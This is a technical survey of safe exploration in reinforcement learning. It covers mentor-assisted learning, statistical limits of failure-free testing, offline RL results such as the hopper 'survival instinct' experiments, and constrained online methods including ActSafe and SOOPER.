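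The second step concerns a course of action that destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. If ε is 0.1%, this upper bound is about 90% for 100 attempts and 0.7% for 5,000.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and capping exploration can keep its probability low. But the agent is then no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. One author made a similar choice as a child. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

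An agent that weighs expected gains and losses may stop exploring on its own. In one of the paper's examples, a known action gives a reward of 0.5, while another may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or never. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Trying it again would then have an expected value below 0.46, so the agent should stay with the known action.

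A simulator alone does not exempt an agent from the theorem. However well it has matched reality so far, in some conceivable environment the next real attempt will turn out differently from what it predicts. An agent that has to do well in every conceivable environment must therefore still make the attempt. If it trusts the simulator instead, it rules out some environments and gives up the guarantee for those.

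### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from the result. In the limit, its performance at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The approach is only as safe as the mentor, whose own exploration must not cause the disaster. If a mentor can recognise dangerous actions as they arise, a simple veto is better because it interferes less. Cohen and colleagues choose deferral because a mentor who would never take a dangerous sequence of actions might still fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins it.

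*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how often an agent must ask a mentor for help. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent never observes it. The agent aims to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A payoff of 0.999 at every step gives a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

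The agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If the mentor's action was right for one input, using it for another input at distance D lowers the payoff by at most L × D, where L is a constant. Even so, the paper proves that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking the mentor falls to zero has regret approaching 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

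This result comes from small errors adding up. Suppose L is 1 and each input is a random number between 0 and 1. Divide that range into 10,000 sections, and let a coin toss decide which of two actions is right in each. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the others, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. The requirement that similar situations have similar answers keeps the average risk per mistake to 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

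Regret and the rate of asking can both fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Two versions of this condition are sufficient:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension d. A learner that finds out the right action after every choice then needs to make at most d mistakes, even if an adversary picks the inputs.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which it contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions. In this case, the inputs must also be spread out enough that an adversary cannot concentrate them on a few difficult points.

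The coin tosses violate both conditions, because the number of independent answers grows with the number of steps. Under either condition, the paper's algorithm learns which policies agree with the mentor and usually follows one of them, which keeps mistakes rare. It asks the mentor at random from time to time. It also asks whenever the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm is about to take, which limits how bad each mistake can be.

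*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must perform a task as well as avoid catastrophe, when actions can change the agent's situation permanently and nobody resets it. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so an agent without help or prior knowledge can only guess which to take.

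Their measure of regret compares the total reward of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same state and act independently. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven is therefore penalised for every later step, whereas under asymptotic optimality it would not be. Under the same kinds of conditions as before, the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor for help both fall to zero.

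Both bounds shrink slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a situation. A tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1, and 10²² times as many when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It relies on perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which is an unsolved problem, and on a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

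When people can repair a mistake, an AI system can decide whether to ask for help by comparing the average penalties for asking and acting. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and asking a person adds 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking. These are equal when p is about 59%, so a robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, and one that is right 80% of the time should act.

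If a wrong repair added 100 units instead, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis was at least 91% reliable. The threshold never rises above about 94%, however harmful the mistake, because the person is sometimes wrong too. The robot must also estimate its own reliability accurately for the rule to work. A robot that is right 40% of the time but estimates 80% will act, and lose 7 units instead of 5.4. Systems with little data are prone to this overconfidence.

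### Stopping when there is nobody to ask

An agent without a mentor may still have the option of not acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain, which always earns 0, or run an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually with distance from them. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what the policy would have done.

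In this setting, an agent that always begins by running the policy can have an infinite expected loss. This happens if losses grow with an input's distance from familiar ones and extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Many standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every option once.

If every input is very unfamiliar, the agent cannot tell a world in which the policy always succeeds from one in which it does enormous damage. One trial could show which world it is in, but the possible loss is at least as large as everything the agent could hope to gain. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in that case, and the agent should always abstain.

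Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose average regret falls to zero. It runs the policy only within a certain distance of familiar inputs, and only where earlier results have not shown the policy to be harmful. That distance grows with the number of steps ahead, so a longer horizon again justifies more exploration. The result assumes that abstaining, meaning not running the policy, is safe. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight needs another fallback.

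### What a run of clean trials can prove

However a system learns, its designers may want to show that it is safe by testing it. Suppose it fails with probability f in each trial, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The usual 95% standard rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies (1 − f)^n = 0.05, so

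f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would mean in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | about 4,500 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3 |

A system that passes five trials may be extremely safe, and there may be good reason to believe so from other knowledge, but five trials aren't enough to show it. Showing by testing alone that a system would average less than one failure in M uses takes about 3M trials without a failure.

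Kalra and Paddock apply this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2015, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. By the formula above, that record could not rule out a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers.

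The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more driving to measure their death rate as precisely. Less serious harm is easier to study because it is more common. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars do at least as well.

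The formula assumes that the tests resemble later use and that the system stays the same. If 10% of a car's later trips are in snow but none of its test trips were, the car could still fail on about 10% of later trips, even after 10,000 test trips without a failure. A software update that changes how the car drives also weakens the evidence from earlier trips.

Letting a person stop the system makes testing less harmful. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test with a trained driver ready to take over, and can work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed. This reduces the expected harm per trial, so developers can run more trials for the same total harm. They still have to count each crash the driver prevented as a failure of the car, or they will have evidence only that the car and driver are safe together.

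Developers can run millions of trials cheaply in simulation, but a record without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator. They also need to know how often reality differs from the simulator in ways that matter. If they learn this only by checking whether real trips turn out as predicted, the mismatch rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 trips that all match. Detailed measurements, such as braking distances, can provide more information per trip than a pass or fail result.

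GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, lists accelerated testing and scenario testing among the other alternatives in the RAND report. Staging rare dangers on purpose can save much driving. Suppose a child runs into the road once in a million miles. If a car passes 300 realistic staged tests, they rule out a failure rate above about 1% per event, or one failure per 100 million miles. Ordinary driving would take about 300 million miles to provide the same evidence. The saving applies only to dangers that the testers think of, and it depends on knowing how often each one occurs.

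## Simulation experiments with no live trials

Researchers can safely study learning from a fixed record by using a simulator in place of the real system. They record data in the simulator, train a policy on that data alone, then run the policy in the same simulator to see how it behaves.

### The same data with and without trials

Fujimoto and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling over. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on three records without letting it act in the simulator:

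- One record held a million steps from another DDPG learner, which had added heavy random noise to its actions so that the record would cover many situations.
- Another came from a DDPG learner that was training at the same time. Both learners used identical data, but only one of them chose the actions.
- The last held a million steps by an expert, a DDPG policy that had finished training.

On every dataset, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that had supplied the data. The side-by-side experiment isolates the effect of live trials because the two learners shared an algorithm and a dataset. The offline learner did worse in every run, and its value estimates diverged while the online learner's stayed stable. The online learner could correct its overestimates by trying the actions. The offline learner's overestimates went uncorrected because they were for different actions,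 which were never tried.

The failure occurred even when the recorded data was varied or high in quality. The learner trained on the expert's data soon began selecting actions the expert had never taken, because it overestimated their value.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, BCQ, picks the action with the highest estimated value from those that resemble recorded actions. For finite tasks without randomness, they prove that a simple version does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any recorded state. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same failure in Atari video games, where existing algorithms trained on one policy's data did worse than both that policy and an online learner. A version of BCQ did better than the earlier offline methods.

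In the 2025 measurement described earlier, *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* found that unrestrained learners preferred actions close to the maximum size, well beyond the average recorded action. The networks' updates used only recorded actions, so the preference for extremes did not depend on feeding untested estimates back into training. Layer normalisation, a common technique for keeping a network's outputs within bounds, barely helped, and the preferred actions still averaged 94% to 99% of the maximum. On a real plant, the equivalent would be valves fully open or motors at full power. The measurement covers only which actions the networks preferred, not what happened when a robot took them.

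### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimistic algorithms can behave very differently. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained about 16,000 policies, many of them on data in which the reward in each record was replaced with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The hopper normally earns points for staying upright and for speed, so under the negated reward it loses points for every step it stays up.

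The experiments compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer predicts actions from recorded sequences instead of explicitly maximising reward. The table gives their true scores after training on a record of mediocre hopper runs, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The recorded runs averaged 44, and a policy trained only to copy the recorded actions scored 53.

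| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Decision transformer | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |

ATAC did better with every wrong reward than with the true one. With each wrong reward, it also kept the hopper upright for almost all of the 1,000 steps in an episode, compared with 808 steps with the true reward and 457 in the recorded data.

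The way hopper data are collected explains this result. A run ends when the robot falls, so the data don't show what happens after a fall. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about anything outside the data, so its policy keeps the robot upright whatever the reward. In this dataset the longest runs also had the highest scores, so staying within the data was also a good strategy for moving forward. The paper calls the tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct" and the link between staying there and doing well a "positive data bias".

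Part of the effect comes from how the researchers prepared the records. For the runs with wrong rewards, they deleted the steps in which the robot fell. On a record of random movements, ATAC kept the hopper up for 79 steps with the true reward and 959 with the negated one. With the true reward and the falls deleted, it kept the hopper up for 567 steps, so the deletion accounts for much of the improvement.

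The true reward also affected the results indirectly, because for every algorithm except the decision transformer, the researchers tried up to four settings in the simulator and kept the one with the best true score. This selection was not always reliable. One PSPI setting kept the hopper up for an average of 925 steps during tuning, but only 546 in the final test.

Some algorithms did not show the effect. In data from mediocre runs of a two-legged walker, the recorded policy stayed up for 840 steps on average. When trained on this data, ATAC lasted at least 997 steps with each wrong reward, but CQL lasted only 105 steps with zero rewards and 87 with random ones. An algorithm designed to be pessimistic can therefore be far less safe than the policy it learned from.

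The effect also depends on the task. Runs with the half-cheetah, another simulated robot, never end early, so good and bad runs are equally long. When the rewards were wrong, the algorithms mostly did no better on this task than copying.

The researchers found more positive results with robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening doors and pushing objects. Each of the 15 records held 10 runs by a hand-written policy and 100 by the same policy with random noise added. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards usually succeeded about as often as copying, or more often. CQL's results varied by task. It closed drawers at least 96% of the time with each wrong reward, but its success at opening doors fell from 82% with the true reward to 12% or less with the wrong ones. On many tasks, copying did better than offline learning with the true reward.

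### How a record can protect or mislead

A small grid world shows the mechanism. An agent has 20 moves to reach a key while avoiding lava. Reaching the key earns 1 point, touching lava loses 1, and other moves lose 0.01. In 100 of the 500 recorded episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there, and in the other 400 it touches lava, which ends the recording.

A policy that copies the most common action in each state walks into the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI, the pessimistic algorithm of Jin and colleagues described earlier, scored 0.92, the highest possible score, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. PEVI gives the lowest possible value to any state where the record contains no next action, including the lava, where the recording stopped. The only recorded route that lasts all 20 moves leads to the key, so PEVI takes it even when the rewards are meaningless.

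The general theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the recorded reward subject to staying within the data. If every policy that stays there is nearly optimal for the true task, the learned policy will be nearly optimal too. Its safety guarantee has the form

(1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the policy has left the data by step t) ≤ a small number

where the sum runs over all steps t, and the bound shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Because γ is below 1, early steps count most. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the data at each step. The left-hand side is then only about 1%, but over 10,000 steps the policy has a 63% chance of leaving at least once. A guarantee that looks strong for one short task can thus be weak for a system that runs continuously.

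The theorem also explains why a narrower record can make a pessimistic learner safer. If the record contains only a few good ways of behaving, the learner has little choice but to follow one of them. A varied record offers more ways to stay within the data, including bad ones, so the learner needs an accurate reward to tell them apart. For example, on a half-cheetah record that mixed mediocre and expert runs, CQL scored 75 with the true reward and 42 with the negated one. The paper concludes that collecting diverse data "might not be necessary or helpful", contrary to common advice.

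This supports allowing few live trials only if the record contains a good policy and somebody has kept bad behaviour out of it or cut that behaviour short. If the reward is accurate, wider data also let a learner find a better policy. Narrow data give no protection when the learner is unrestrained, as Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment with expert data showed.

The same mechanism can also produce behaviour the designer does not want. If the grid-world recordings had stopped at the key and continued after the lava, a sufficiently pessimistic learner would have avoided the key because the data ended there. According to the paper, when data are biased against the user's intention, even the correct reward will not produce the right behaviour. A related problem arose in the robot-arm tasks, where the original software ran every episode for 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeded. The researchers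 changed it so that success ended the episode and counted as a state that lasts forever.

Social bias in the recorded data raises a similar problem. If past decisions treated one group unfairly, a pessimistic learner may repeat them, and according to the paper, relabelling the data with a different reward cannot easily correct this. But the same tendency to repeat past decisions is useful where collecting examples of harm would be unethical. A medical system, for instance, might learn to avoid harmful treatments without anyone first harming patients to provide examples.

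### Tests against a cost limit

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" also tested safety directly, using 16 datasets from simulated robots that must perform tasks while avoiding hazards. It deleted every step with a safety cost and ran ATAC and PSPI on the remaining data, with no other safety mechanism.

The benchmark reports normalised cost, which is the total cost of a run divided by the cost limit. A value of 2 means twice the permitted harm, and a policy counts as safe if its average is 1 or less. The benchmark averages the results for limits of 20, 40 and 80, which is equivalent to dividing a policy's cost by 34.29.

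By this measure, ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialised method for each task, which had used the full record including the costly steps, was safe on 7. ATAC and PSPI failed worst on tasks that involve driving in a circle, where ATAC's normalised cost reached 5.96, or about 204 units per run, although its training data contained no costly steps. The paper suggests that these records make it hard to learn a safe policy, since the specialised methods struggled with them too. Its theory also does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, even when one exists.

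More recent methods have not solved the problem. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, compared their method, BCRL, with four others built for safe offline learning. The table shows the average normalised cost for each of three groups of simulated tasks, 38 tasks in all.

| Method | SafetyGym (21 robot tasks) | BulletGym (8 robot tasks) | MetaDrive (9 driving tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
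| CDT | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| CCAC | 3.18 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| LSPC | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Three of the five methods exceeded the cost limit on average in at least two groups of tasks. CCAC's cost on the SafetyGym tasks was over three times the limit. Its cost on the driving tasks was almost zero, but mainly because it achieved nothing there. Its average reward on those tasks was slightly below zero, compared with 0.69 for BCRL.

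BCRL first learns the lowest future cost that can follow each action, ignoring reward. It then tracks how much of the cost limit remains and learns to choose only among actions that can stay within it. For example, if the limit is 20 and a robot has already incurred 15, BCRL rules out any action that will add at least 8 more. For tasks with random outcomes, it adjusts the remaining allowance at each step so that the expected total still meets the limit. The proof assumes that the lowest future costs are correct, but in practice BCRL has to estimate them from the record.

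An average can also hide dangerous runs. On one task, BCRL's normalised cost was 0.79, with a spread of ±2.10. Since costs cannot be negative, some results must have been far above the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between meeting a limit on average and meeting it in every run. If nine runs have zero cost and one has a cost ten times the limit, the average exactly meets the limit.

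Their method is designed to meet the stricter standard. The ideal version gives zero probability to any run that would exceed the limit and favours higher-reward runs among the rest. A solution exists if at least a share e^(−ε) of the behaviour policy's runs stay within the limit, where ε sets how far the new policy may depart from the old one. With ε = 3, that share is about 5%. The guarantee of no violations applies only to the ideal version, which the method must approximate in practice with a learned model.

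### What simulated harm leaves out

These experiments isolate the errors that come from limited data, because the same simulator produces the data and tests the policy. A real plant may have changed since its data was recorded. The simulator also labels every unsafe step correctly, whereas real logs may omit a near-accident that no sensor registered.

The tests are also too small to detect rare harm. The survival-instinct experiments with the hopper used 500 test episodes for each combination of algorithm, record and reward. Even if the hopper never fell in 500 episodes, the formula in the previous section shows that its failure rate could still be 0.6%, or about 60 falls in 10,000 uses. The software also restarts the robot after a simulated fall, so these tests don't measure whether a real machine or a person could recover.

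A cost measure covers only the harms its designers included. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies to steer ships through the Singapore Strait using historical traffic data. CCAC had the lowest rate of close encounters with other ships, at 0.11 compared with 0.30 for the recorded navigators, so it would have ranked as the safest method on that measure alone. But its ships never completed their routes, and they averaged 21 metres per second, almost five times the navigators' speed.

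### Choosing a policy with few tests

Many offline learning studies depend on live tests that researchers do not count. Most algorithms have several settings, and researchers often train a policy with each combination, run all the policies in the simulator and report the best. Someone running a real industrial plant might be able to test only one or two.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, measured how much this matters. Their budget B is the number of policies that a user can run on the real system before choosing one. If there are N trained policies and the user picks B of them at random, the expected score of the best is

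Σ Vᵢ × [(i/N)ᴮ − ((i − 1)/N)ᴮ]

where the sum runs over all N policies and Vᵢ is the score of the i-th worst. The term in brackets is the chance that policy i is the best one tested. With 30 policies, a single test has a 10% chance of finding one of the top three, and eight tests have a 57% chance. Extra tests help most when an algorithm's results vary widely with its settings.

On one set of hopper data, copying the recorded actions scored 1,794 with one test, slightly ahead of CQL's 1,773. Copying had only three settings to try, and its best score was 2,179. CQL was still slightly below that with four tests, but reached 2,391 with eight and 2,832 with thirty. A paper that reported only the thirty-test score would make CQL look like a much better choice than copying, even for a user who could run only three tests. Copying was also competitive with small numbers of tests in simulated finance,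 energy-management and industrial tasks.

Testing can cause harm. The thirty CQL policies averaged 1,773, so a user who tested them all to find the one that scored 2,832 would have to run many much weaker policies on the real system. Methods that rank policies from recorded data alone might reduce the number of tests, but Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that picking at random could be competitive with them when only a few policies could be tested.

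Even this way of counting may understate the number of live trials, because each policy's score in their finance, energy and industrial experiments was an average over 100 test runs for each of three random seeds. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) instead counted single test episodes. They trained 20 policies with each of ten algorithms on each of nine datasets. They repeatedly drew eight of an algorithm's policies and simulated a user who tests them one episode at a time, concentrating on those that look promising.

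No algorithm did consistently well. ReBRAC was the best for at least one number of tests on five of the nine datasets, and IQL on four. Three algorithms that plan with a learned model, including MOPO, never did better than copying outside simulated locomotion, the kind of task their designers had used to develop them. Following earlier studies, Jackson and colleagues also gave these algorithms something a real user would lack, the simulator's own rule for when an episode ends, so they did not have to learn from data what counts as a fall.

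A few extra tests sometimes led to a worse choice. Some hopper policies, which Jackson and colleagues call "distractor policies", had a lower average score than others but a higher best score. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while seven others score 100 in 30% of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 44. After one test of each, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the seven has scored 100, so a user who keeps the policy with the highest score will usually reject the reliable one. More tests of each policy would correct the mistake, but a small test budget may not allow them. This error is particularly bad for safety because it favours policies that do very well in some runs and fail in others.

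### Preparing a policy for later trials

In the experiments so far, the policy stays fixed after training. In a position paper from September 2026, Ni and colleagues argue that conservatism is the wrong main aim if the policy will keep learning from interaction. A cautious policy gives almost no probability to actions outside the record, so later training may rarely try them, even if some are better. Caution can also leave a policy unprepared for unfamiliar situations, because its training concentrated on familiar ones.

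They propose training "adaptive policy priors", meaning policies that can remember what has happened since deployment, try uncertain actions and correct their own mistakes. One way is to train a policy across many models that fit the record. The policy can then adapt without any change to its network, by favouring the models that best match what it observes. As in the previous section's exploration examples, trying uncertain actions is most worthwhile when mistakes do little harm and the policy will be used many more times.

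Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary and say that an adaptive policy can also be risk-averse. They acknowledge that relaxing conservatism brings back the overestimated values that Fujimoto and colleagues found, although planning further ahead may control them. The evidence that adaptive policies do better comes mainly from simple choice problems and modified versions of existing tasks, because standard benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves after offline training.

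## Simulation experiments with a few live trials

The policies in this section act while they learn, whereas those in the previous section learned from data that had already been recorded. Their trials are live only within a simulation, where a crash does no real damage and the software resets the robot. Researchers can therefore count both the trials a learner uses and the harm it would have done in the real world. If fewer trials are safer, algorithms that learn from less data should do less harm while learning.

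### Widening the safe region

Most of these algorithms repeat the same few steps. In a simple example, a cart drives towards a wall and must be able to stop within 5 metres. Its stopping distance is k × v², where v is its speed in metres per second and k is unknown.

1. Start from a policy believed to be safe, such as driving at 2 metres per second.
2. Fit a model to the data so far and measure its uncertainty. Suppose the data are consistent with any k from 0.1 to 0.5.
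3. Plan under the worst plausible model. If k is 0.5, the cart can stop in time at speeds up to about 3.2.
4. Among the permitted speeds, try one that will teach the model a lot, and add the result to the data.
5. Plan again with the smaller uncertainty. If k must now lie between 0.15 and 0.25, the cart may go up to about 4.5.

A planner that used only the middle of the first range, 0.3, would try 4.1 metres per second at once. If k were really 0.4, the cart would need 6.7 metres and would hit the wall.

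As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, apply these steps to policies for whole tasks. Their algorithm, ActSafe, learns a mean prediction μ of the next state and a standard deviation σ for that prediction. It treats a model f as plausible if f(s, a) lies within β × σ(s, a) of μ(s, a) for every state and action, where β sets the width of the range. A policy π passes the safety test if

max C(π, f) ≤ d

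where the maximum runs over all plausible models, C(π, f) is the expected harm in one episode if f is true, and d is the cost limit.

For a set number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task's reward and runs the permitted policy that will visit the most uncertain situations. The results rule out some models, so more policies pass the test. ActSafe then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that pass.

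The guarantee assumes that at least one safe policy is known at the start and that the system's true behaviour is a smooth function whose norm, a measure of how large the function is and how sharply it varies, is below a known bound. Under these and some technical conditions, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability. After enough episodes, the final policy is also close to the best one that ActSafe can reach by widening its safe set. The number of episodes required may be very large, because it grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many.

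### What ActSafe's trials cost

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every point. ActSafe stayed within the safety limits during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the mean prediction alone broke the limits, and so did OPAX, an algorithm that seeks out uncertainty without any safety test. All three had ten episodes, so the number of trials cannot explain the difference in harm. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

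For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and set the penalty for uncertainty by hand, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. ActSafe still broke the safety limit much less than three existing methods, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them, LAMBDA.

These experiments used five million steps, or 5,000 episodes. Unsafe behaviour did not count in the first 200 episodes, because an untrained network cannot yet tell safe actions from dangerous ones. On a real robot, somebody would have to collect the data from those early episodes under supervision or in a place where mistakes do little harm. Each of the remaining 4,800 episodes had a limit of roughly 25 steps spent hitting an obstacle or inside a hazard zone. This limit controls the harm per episode, but the total grows with the number of episodes.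 A learner that exactly met the limit every time would accumulate about 120,000 such steps.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from one cautious policy that can take over at any moment. At each step, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the safety penalties so far to a pessimistic estimate of those still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

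Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has incurred 10. If the estimate for the proposed action is 12, the total is 22 and the robot may proceed. If the estimate is 16, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes control. The estimate includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty, so takeovers should become rarer as the model improves.

SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the learned model, where unsafe attempts harm nobody. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the exploring policy is credited with a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have collected from there. The exploring policy therefore gets more reward by avoiding takeovers whenever it can safely do better. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early stopping, the policy's measured level of unsafe behavior stayed high on both tasks they tested.

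Their theorem requires assumptions like ActSafe's, plus a safe fallback. It guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It also bounds the total reward lost during learning, whereas ActSafe's theorem allows poor rewards throughout exploration.

The cautious policy can be trained in an imperfect simulator. Wendl and colleagues used many randomised versions of the simulator and added a penalty wherever the versions disagreed about what would happen next. The policy can also be trained on a fixed dataset, using MOPO's penalty for uncertainty. In that case, a few live trials can depend on many earlier ones. Although the aim is to manage with scarce data, the dataset for their simulated navigation task held two million steps. For a real remote-controlled car, they used 25,000 steps, or about ten minutes of driving.

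In five simulated tasks, including humanoid walking, the policy was first trained in a simulator whose physics differed from the test system's. SOOPER kept its average penalty for unsafe behavior within the limit throughout learning on all five tasks. It earned at least as much reward as every competing method that also stayed within the limit, and all of these methods started from the same cautious policy. Each average covered 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

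The cautious policy also reduced the number of trials needed. In one test, the robot had 200 episodes to learn to reach a goal half as wide as the one it had trained on. Learners that started from scratch failed, even with a safe fallback. A learner that started from the earlier policy, with emergency braking as its fallback, stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### If the fallback is unsafe

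The theorem requires the cautious policy to be safe when started from any state, including states it would never have entered by itself, because it has to recover from wherever the exploring policy leaves it.

If the fallback is unsafe and the model detects this, the estimated cost exceeds the limit at the first step, and SOOPER switches to the unsafe fallback because it has no other option. If the model fails to detect the danger, SOOPER may switch too late to prevent harm. In the example above, if the estimate of 12 should have been 40, the robot would proceed with an expected total of 50, twice the limit.

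Wendl and colleagues tested fallbacks with different degrees of caution and also added random disturbances to the robots' actions. SOOPER stayed within the limit, but every fallback was already cautious enough. The experiments therefore show that SOOPER can overcome unnecessary caution, but provide little evidence about what happens when a fallback is not cautious enough. That is a realistic concern, since most of the safe offline methods compared in the previous section exceeded their cost limits on some groups of tasks. Testing the fallback on the real system would help, but would itself require live trials.

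### Requiring safety in every sampled model

ActSafe's worst-case test is hard to compute, because there are infinitely many plausible models. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to stay within the limit, with some margin, in every one. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real system, the policy is safe there too. The number of models M needed for this to happen with probability 1 − δ is

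M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − exp(−m × (B²/2 + φ)))

where m is the number of state variables, B is the bound on the norm, and φ is a positive number that grows as the required match becomes closer. Even if φ were zero, a system with three state variables and B = 3 would need more than two million models for 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer are enough in practice. The version people can run therefore relies on experience as well as the theorem.

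On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. Planning with the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

The method also avoids a separate exploration phase. It maximises reward from the start, but each episode must pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already does this, the requirement has no effect. Learning stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement. On the pendulum, the method reached a good policy in fewer episodes than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

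### Constants that nobody can check

These algorithms build on safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a few settings, such as a controller's, by trying them on the real system. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, fits a Gaussian process to the results and tries only settings whose predicted score, minus β standard deviations, is above a safety threshold. A valid β depends on the norm of the unknown function from settings to scores.

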